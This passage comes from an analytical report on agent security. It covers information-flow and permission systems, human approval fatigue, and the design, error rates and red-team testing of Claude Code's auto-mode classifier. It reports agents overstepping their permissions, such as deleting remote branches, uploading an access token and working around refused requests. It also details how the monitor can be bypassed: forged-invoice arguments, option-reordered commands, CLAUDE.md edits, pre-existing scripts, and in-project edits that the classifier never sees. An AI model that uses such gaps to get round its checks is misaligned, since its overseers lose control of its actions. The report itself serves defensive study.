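| GPT-4o, Fides with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1, unprotected | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| o1, simple agent with policies | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| o1, Fides with policies | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

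Fides completes far fewer tasks than the unprotected agents, although Costa and colleagues call the loss of usefulness modest. Averaged over the four columns, completion falls from about 84% to 50% with GPT-4o, and from 84% to 61% with o1. Fides still completes more tasks on average than the simple agent under policies. A better model helps because it makes fewer mistakes with the variables, but part of the loss would remain even with a perfect one. In 44% of the banking tasks, the agent has to choose its next steps from what it reads, for example by following instructions in a file, and the policies are meant to prevent this when the file is untrusted.

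The queries to the quarantined LLM also add time and computation, which the researchers acknowledge but do not measure. Fides does not stop information from leaking through the agent's choices. If an agent writes to a heart specialist about one patient and a cancer specialist about another, anyone who can see the recipients learns something about each diagnosis. Preventing this would mean blocking almost every outgoing call after the agent had handled private data.

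Under the payment policy that Costa and colleagues tested, Fides could still pay a forged invoice. If the user asks the agent to pay the invoice that arrived today, the main model's payment call counts as trusted because it follows from the user's request. The quarantined LLM extracts the account number from the email, and the main model passes it on without seeing it. The policy checks the label of the call but not the labels of its arguments, so the money goes to whatever account the email named. A stricter policy could require trusted arguments too, but it would also block payment of genuine invoices whose account numbers came from untrusted emails. A rule like Progent's fits this case better because it can compare the account number with the approved list, whatever the number's source.

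### Who writes the rules

An administrator who knows the suppliers could write the three invoice rules in an afternoon. Rules for a general assistant are harder to write, so Progent combines fixed rules from the organisation, developer and user with rules an LLM writes for each task. The LLM cannot allow anything the fixed rules forbid. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. It also warns that text planted in a tool's output could cause an update that relaxes the rules. The solver's check answers this second objection only if somebody reviews the expansions of permissions.

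An LLM that writes rules becomes part of the trusted computing base, even though the checker that applies them is ordinary software. There is evidence that models do this job poorly. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a 2026 study of permission-boundary inference, the task of working out which permissions an agent needs, in which frontier models omitted permissions the task required and granted others that were unused or sensitive. Telling a model to be stricter would therefore not be enough, since it might remove some excess permissions but omit more of the necessary ones. The study concluded that the problem is not one of finding the right balance between conservative and permissive.

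Agents also tend to pick more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents did so in more than 30% of cases, although a less privileged tool would have been enough. Real tasks may be harder to judge than such tests. ToolPrivBench, a benchmark for the same behaviour, excludes scenarios where it was unclear which tool had more privilege, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*.

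These findings are compatible with Progent's low attack rates, because an excess permission raises the attack rate only if one of the benchmark's attacks exploits it. On AgentDojo, the researchers also allowed all non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start, so the LLM could not make a task fail by omitting one of them. A company that lets an LLM write its rules should therefore count unused permissions and the legitimate calls the checker blocks, as well as measuring the attack rate.

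Fides needs somebody to label every source of data. Software can infer some labels, for example by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. Costa and colleagues also mention upgrading a document to trusted after a classifier finds no planted instructions in it. The label would then depend on a model's judgement again, and they warn that such upgrades can weaken the guarantees.

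### Permissions that combine

Rules can be right for each agent and still allow harm when the agents work together. Suppose the company adds a second agent that updates its list of approved suppliers from emails announcing new bank details. An attacker poses as a supplier and persuades this agent to change an account number. The first agent then pays the attacker without breaking any of the three rules. A single agent can also cause harm through a series of permitted steps. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) give the example of a harmless command to list files that prepares for a command to delete them.

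In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege is not enough, because an agent may influence other agents that have permissions it lacks, or approve access to data it cannot read itself. Parisel proposes an additional criterion, least autonomy, which counts an agent's own permissions together with those of every agent it can influence.

The method represents the company as a tree that branches into divisions, departments and finally individual resources. The distance between two actions a and b is

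d(a, b) = F · 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the data. Actions in the same department are therefore close together, and actions in different divisions are far apart.

One agent can influence another if it writes to a resource that the other reads, or if the two communicate directly. For a shared resource, the method takes the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. If this distance reaches a threshold θ chosen by the security team, the method records a link. A design satisfies least autonomy if the security team has authorised every link, no agent's combined permissions span more than a set distance, and linked agents cannot work together to get around an approval or connect parts of the company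 that policy keeps separate.

Parisel illustrates this with an invented company where one agent requests the release of a finance resource and another decides whether to grant it. The requesting agent also writes the evidence that the deciding agent reads, so it can manipulate the decision. The method flags this pair. The requesting agent can write a market-risk report in Finance, and the deciding agent can read a deployment policy in Engineering. Both departments belong to a division at depth 1, and F is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × 2⁻³ (about 0.219), which is exactly the example's threshold.

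But the report and the deployment policy have nothing to do with the release. If the deciding agent loses access to the deployment policy, the largest distance falls to 1.75 × 2⁻⁵, or about 0.055, and the link disappears. The method then approves the design. Reducing an agent's permissions, which is normally good practice, has hidden the fact that the requesting agent still writes the evidence for its own request.

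The method would probably miss the two invoice agents for the same reason, since both work in finance. Parisel presents the distance as a measure of how far authority reaches across an organisation, not of how much harm an action can do. Interactions at a shared resource are left to ordinary access controls, but those controls permitted every step in the invoice case. Lowering θ would reveal more local links, but the method would report a way around an approval only if someone had already recorded that the supplier list controls payments.

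Parisel's argument against checking permissions one agent at a time is therefore stronger than the proposed measure. Zabolotnii agrees with that argument but would keep the permission rules and add mandatory conditions on the task as a whole. For the invoice agents, one condition could be that new bank details take effect only after an employee phones the supplier on a number already on file.

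## Human approval: how often people stop a dangerous command

Designs that restrict an agent, such as Progent and Meta's Rule of Two, often leave exceptions to a person. This assumes that the person will read the request and judge it. Much of the evidence comes from coding agents, whose users answer such requests throughout the day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it first shows the command in a permission prompt, which the developer approves or refuses.

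### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a direct test of the assumption. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

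The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), a false-negative rate of 86.4%. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, decides in the person's place. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that it blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that a tester refused. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

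| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the number of commands stopped would have risen from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught 6, so the commands the classifier missed may have been harder for people to recognise too, although 6 is a small number to judge from.

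In the earlier example, a $2 check was worth making only if the reviewer caught more than 20% of harmful actions. A reviewer who catches 13.6% saves $1.36 per check, and one who catches 5% saves 50 cents.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default on most of its plans, so it had an interest in showing that people miss dangerous commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wants independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection, but he accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

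The testers were also paid to work in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have read commands less carefully than developers whose own files are at stake. But people who know they are being evaluated have a reason to be careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. Even if people stopped such commands three times as often in real work, they would still miss more than half of them.

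The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain evidence of fatigue, because Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when the dangerous prompt appeared. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who saw the dangerous one after 50 others may have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the accounts had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Among flagged sessions, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences in who prefers manual approval and what they work on.

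### What users approve, and what they switch off

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many people click by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the requests are probably safe. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of reflexive clicking, because careful reviewers would also approve most requests if most were harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only the dangerous commands approves 99.9%.

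Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring another approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how often they would notice a dangerous plan.

Users' settings are clearer evidence that they want fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is almost as broad as allowing any command, because a Python program can also delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask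 again" for shell commands. Prompts were switched off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions, so even an attentive user could not refuse a command in them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to files, examines 290 reports and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, users had allowed actions without approval prompts, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

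Developers' own accounts are consistent with this evidence. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster, and another often approved requests because they were rushing to deliver. Repeated approvals may therefore reflect only fatigue, and Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat them as a lasting preference.

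Developers who review code carefully do not seem much more careful about approving actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Reading the code afterwards cannot replace reading the request, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

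Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. These self-reports from a single survey can't establish causation, but they give companies little reason to expect that warning staff will fix the problem.

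### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how users' supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%. More experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

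Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent and have not necessarily stopped supervising it. They let it work and step in when something goes wrong. The company notes other possible explanations, including that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Some of the move to automatic approval may also come from users who never liked Claude Code's default setting, which required manual approval.

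People mostly interrupt an agent because it has misunderstood its task, and interrupting works well for that. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons listed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A person can interrupt such a command only if they are watching at the right moment, whereas an approval prompt at least makes the agent wait.

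Watching agents also gets harder as they work for longer. A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers and other developers, people had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

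Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. The tester study supports its objection to mandatory approval, but no comparable experiment has measured how many dangerous commands people stop by monitoring.

### When people do notice

Psychologists have studied similar failures for decades as automation bias, the tendency to over-trust automated output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 aviation study by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present. It also cites 2020 research in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. A permission prompt creates the same situation because the agent has already proposed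 the command and the person only has to agree.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this bias from the fatigue that repeated requests cause. Asking for approval less often helps only with fatigue. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can explain only a small part of their failure.

People did much better in an experiment with a different kind of request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on each action separately. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions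 and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Yan's participants had no other work to do, and each request stated in plain language what would happen, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Over a third of the requests were also out of bounds, so participants had regular reminders to pay attention. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones. Buying a lounge pass also isn't dangerous, and some people may have wanted one.

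Reducing the number of requests did not by itself help Yan's participants. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to participants, who blocked 53.9% of the overreach. A third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment cannot establish the cause of the low rate.

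The content of an approval request probably matters as much as its frequency. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its reports partly to uninformative prompts, which display a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which list the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to let through destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action. The diff may help by giving them something concrete to check, or these developers may just be more careful.

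Better displays can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, with 12 participants each, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, one participant used the agent to order a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed all three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart contained only two. The researchers later designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

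Approving whole plans calls for caution. A plan is shorter than a list of commands, and Claude Code's users clearly engage with it. But participants in the Microsoft-led studies who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and displays that emphasised the overall process made this worse. For example, a plan to "clear out old test data" may be sensible even though the command that carries it out deletes the customer database.

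### Irreversible actions

Asking reviewers about fewer, riskier actions can save money even if they do not become more attentive. In the earlier example, a reviewer who saw only the 50 riskiest of 1,000 daily actions caught 90% of the harmful ones among them, which now looks very optimistic. But if the reviewer caught only 17%, the early-session rate in Anthropic's study, each $2 check would still save $17 on average, and at 5% it would save $5. Most of the gain comes from choosing actions that are more likely to be harmful.

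Irreversible actions are the natural candidates for human approval, because a later check cannot undo a mistake. They also seem to be rare. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 actions would need approval for eight, though the real number depends on the work and on whether someone keeps backups. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should state whether and how an action can be undone, and require additional confirmation if it can't.

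Developers already do this to some extent. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected ones. OpenAI designed its browser agent, Operator, similarly. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

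People may also know things that no model does, such as whether a colleague still needs an old folder. Somebody also has to answer for the loss if a command does damage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which is met when a system's behaviour can be attributed to a person who understood it and could influence it. Approving a prompt without reading it would meet this condition only formally. Anthropic argues that its classifier outperforms manual approval, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

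Withholding a permission from the agent, so that a person has to carry out the action, is a stronger safeguard than asking for approval, because an inattentive person will approve a prompt but won't carry out the action themselves. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees prefers to delete files personally even when the agent has a good reason to delete them, and another would probably change system settings by hand. This takes more time per action, which may be acceptable for eight actions in 1,000 but not for all of them.

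People disagree about which actions should need human approval. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The study also cites attacks that flood reviewers with requests. An attacker who can influence the agent could make it request approval for many harmless actions before the dangerous one, so a sudden rise in requests should itself be a reason to stop the agent.

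A refusal also has to limit what the agent does afterwards. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. Agents routinely try another method when one is blocked, and the alternative is often harmless. But if the developer had meant to forbid the result and not just the specific commands, only a permission rule covering every way to reach that result would have enforced the decision.

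## Approval by a second model: Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, a classifier allows or blocks actions in the developer's place by comparing them with written rules and the user's request. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as a research preview on one subscription plan, for people who would otherwise turn off permission checks. Auto mode depends on judgement, as manual approval does, but Anthropic wrote down what it was willing to trust and has published the classifier's error rates.

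### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic keeps a log of its own agents' misbehaviour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives three examples. Claude deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted to alter the structure of a production database. The company lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

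- **Overeager behaviour.** The agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find.
- **Honest mistakes.** The agent misjudges how much an action will affect, such as when it takes a shared resource for a test copy.
- **Prompt injection.** Planted text redirects the agent to an attacker's task.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic said it did not currently see this in practice, though it checks every model for it before release.

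The design relies on the user's messages as evidence of what the user wants, on version control to reverse bad edits, and on the classifier. Given the four threats listed, it can't rely on the agent's judgement, the agent's explanations or the text the agent reads. Blocking an action works against all four, because the classifier doesn't have to identify why the agent proposed it. But Anthropic tuned the classifier to the first two threats, which it had seen in internal testing.

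The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one logged case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode should block this, since the job might have belonged to someone else.

### What the classifier trusts

By default, the classifier trusts the agent's working directory and that repository's remotes, which are the server copies that developers send their changes to. According to Anthropic's documentation, it trusts only the remotes that were configured when the session started. Otherwise, an agent could add an outside server as a remote and send it the code as if this were a routine update. The classifier treats the company's other repositories, cloud storage and internal websites as external until someone lists them as trusted.

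These lists are in prose. An administrator or developer describes the organisation's systems as they would to a new engineer, and the classifier reads the description together with its rules. Listing a storage location as trusted allows the agent to send data there but not to delete what it contains. Further settings decide what the classifier blocks:

- A hard-deny rule blocks an action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers exfiltration, which means sending data to outsiders.
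- A soft-deny rule blocks an action, such as overwriting a repository's history, unless an exception applies or the user explicitly asked for that exact action.
- An allow rule creates an exception to soft-deny rules.

These protections are easy to weaken by accident. Anthropic explains that a developer's own exception can override the organisation's soft-deny rule. A custom list also replaces the built-in one unless it includes a keyword that keeps the defaults. An organisation that adds one soft-deny rule and forgets the keyword loses every built-in soft-deny rule, including those on production deployments.

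Anthropic recommends ordinary deny rules for actions that must never happen. Claude Code checks these rules before it consults the classifier. They are deterministic, like Progent's, but they catch only the commands their wording covers. For example, a rule that asks for approval of commands beginning with "git push" misses the same command when an option comes before "push".

Claude Code ignores classifier settings stored in the repository, because a contributor could use them to grant exceptions. However, the classifier reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that is often in the same repository. Anthropic's example of such an instruction is a restriction, "never force push", but anyone who can edit the file can add any text for the classifier to read. A company should therefore review changes to CLAUDE.md as carefully as changes to its security settings.

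### The path of a tool call

Suppose a user asks Claude to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. Claude reads the project's notes on branch names, corrects one of the notes, and then issues a command to delete every remote branch whose name matches a pattern.

The reading passes at the first tier, which covers tools that cannot change anything and any actions the user's own rules allow. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary programs to run, because under those rules the commands that can do the most damage would never reach the classifier.

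The correction passes at the second tier, which allows edits to files inside the project without consulting the classifier, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. But edits to protected files, such as Git's own records and the scripts that run when a terminal opens, go to the classifier.

The deletion goes to the third tier, as do most shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and file operations outside the project. In the first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. If it answers no, the command runs. Otherwise the same input goes through a second stage, where the classifier reasons step by step. It compares the action with the blocking rules, looks for an exception and then considers what the user authorised. The deletion is irreversible, no exception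 applies, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The classifier therefore blocks the command, and Claude receives the reason with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.

Two stages use less computation than one thorough check, since most actions need only a single word of output. The second stage also reuses most of the first stage's processing, because only the final instruction differs.

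### What the classifier does not receive

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's prose and the results its tools return. It removes the prose because the agent might argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. It removes tool results because planted instructions arrive in them. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an unknown web address, the classifier never receives the file, but it does receive the tool call that would send the passwords, which is suspicious whatever prompted it.

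Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when its input included the agent's prose and tool results, perhaps because the agent's account of events influenced it. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

The classifier therefore cannot determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job abc123, the ID may have come from a search, or the agent may have made it up. Claude Code now restores some of the missing information. Before a command that could discard work, it checks whether the repository has uncommitted changes and passes the result to the classifier. A fixed program writes this message, so an attacker has little control over its wording.

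The classifier also can't inspect code that the agent runs but did not write. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the script's text is in an earlier tool call, and the classifier is supposed to judge what the script does. When a script was already in the repository, the classifier gets only its name. Willison describes a similar problem with packages, the ready-made software that developers download. A package's instructions could ask the agent to run an innocent-sounding helper program that steals data, and he is not sure how any version of auto mode could prevent it.

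A user's restrictions can disappear too. If a user says "don't push", the classifier finds this instruction in the conversation at each check and blocks pushes. But Claude Code condenses long conversations, which may remove the instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

The agent still reads tool results, so a separate program scans them first and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection. To succeed, a planted instruction must influence the agent despite any warning, and the resulting action must look safe and authorised to a classifier that never read the instruction. This makes the two checks less likely to fail for the same reason, but they can still fail together if the attacker chooses an action that resembles ordinary work.

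### Subagents and repeated blocks

Claude can delegate part of a task to a subagent, another instance of the agent with its own instructions. A classifier that monitors only the subagent treats those instructions as the user's message, so the delegated task appears authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user said.

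The subagent's own actions then go through the same tiers. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, because planted text may have misled it during the task. If the review finds a problem, Claude still receives the subagent's report, with a security warning at the top. The review doesn't undo the subagent's work, and Claude has to decide how much of the report to believe.

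A block does not normally stop the session, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts asking the user for approval again. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless calls to produce 20 blocks. Reaching the 20-block limit much sooner suggests that the agent is repeatedly trying something it shouldn't or that the settings don't fit the company's systems.

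The limit offers less reassurance against an agent that varies its approach. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed about 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). Real attempts are not independent, since the classifier may reject the same bad idea every time. In March, auto mode ended unattended runs that reached the limit, because nobody was there to ask. According to Anthropic's November documentation, such runs now continue without the blocked action, so the limit no longer restricts how often an unattended agent can try.

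### Error rates and false alarms

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first consisted of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second had 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. For the third, the company generated 1,000 attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders.

| | Harmless calls blocked (real traffic) | Dangerous actions missed (real, overeager) | Exfiltration attempts missed (synthetic) |
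|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday work and also the least certain. It amounts to about nine misses in 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate between roughly 9% and 30%. The 52 also include only actions that somebody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on unnoticed ones.

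In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier accepted this as permission to overwrite the repository's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm. Under its current documentation, an approval must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite, and normally covers only one action.

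Even a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous. The classifier blocks about 8 of them and lets 2 pass, and it also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless calls, or about 40. Only 8 of its 48 blocks are right, or one in six. In general, if p is the share of calls that are dangerous, r the share of those that the classifier catches and f its false-positive rate, the share of blocks that are right is

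p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f).

The share of blocks that are right depends heavily on p, the share of calls that are dangerous, and Anthropic has not published p. If one call in 100 were dangerous, about two-thirds of the blocks would be right.

The same calculation explains the second stage. The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless calls and let fewer than one dangerous call through. Adding the second stage prevents about 810 of those false alarms but lets about one more dangerous call through. After a false alarm, Claude usually retries once with a different approach. False alarms can also teach users that blocks are mistakes, and a user who routinely approves blocked actions will eventually approve a dangerous one.

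Base rates also matter when interpreting customer reports. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article based on interviews with three companies, reports that the software firm Gusto found a denial in roughly 10% of its sessions. The article takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, false alarms alone would affect 10% of sessions if each had about 26 calls. Gusto would have to check how many of the denials were justified.

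### Tests that Anthropic ran or arranged

In August 2026, alongside its study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic reported two outside tests of auto mode and an analysis of real sessions.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic studied the successful attacks that Apollo shared, then gave the classifier more information about the repository and where data may go. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

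The miss rate across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had studied, fell from 12% to 7%. If the unseen attacks also started at 12%, the changes reported for them imply a new rate of almost 8%, which would mean that most of the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic could not prepare for. Because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, neither rate is an estimate of how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

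Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The firm prepared 72 scenarios, which it did not share with Anthropic, and ran each ten times per model. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the Codex coding agent with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

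The result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because almost every attack on the Claude models failed without it. With all permission checks off, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two attempts in 2,160. The 720 attempts also repeat 72 scenarios, so they are not 720 independent tests. Even if 72 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could be as high as 4%.

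Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to auto mode. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Rehberger looked for an attack on auto mode specifically and, on 26 August, published one that worked against Opus 5. It succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of a variant succeeded in three and four of five. Five runs are too few to estimate a general success rate, and Rehberger does not claim one. But the successful attacks show that Trajectory Labs' result of zero applied to the attacks it tested and not to injection in general.

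Among flagged sessions from real use, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious unrequested harm. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other level of severity. This comparison has a different weakness, because Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind were flagged. Suppose six of every 10,000 sessions in each mode are seriously harmful. If the safety systems flag those six among 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally dangerous.

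Users also choose the mode to suit the task. One Gusto engineer interviewed by Vorwerck switches from auto mode to checking each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same before Claude sends code reviews to colleagues. If other users behave like this, the riskiest work takes place under manual approval, which alone would increase manual approval's share of serious harm. A fair comparison would require assigning the mode at random.

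### Independent tests

Two academic groups have tested auto mode independently of Anthropic, and both found much higher miss rates on tasks they designed to be difficult. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for *Measuring the Permission Gate* in which the user's aim is clear but the target, scope or level of risk is not. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% (plus or minus about seven percentage points) of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

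Part of this comes from the second tier. The classifier never received 93 of the 253 actions, because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual delete command was unavailable, the agent often edited the file that recorded the system's state, which had an equivalent effect. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions in these clean-up tasks. Version control can restore an edited file, but this does not help if another system has already acted on the change.

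The classifier also performed poorly on the 160 actions it did receive, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between this miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to the different tasks. Real users rarely write requests as ambiguous as these. But auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking for clarification, so it is more likely to guess when a request is ambiguous, and the classifier is poor at catching wrong guesses.

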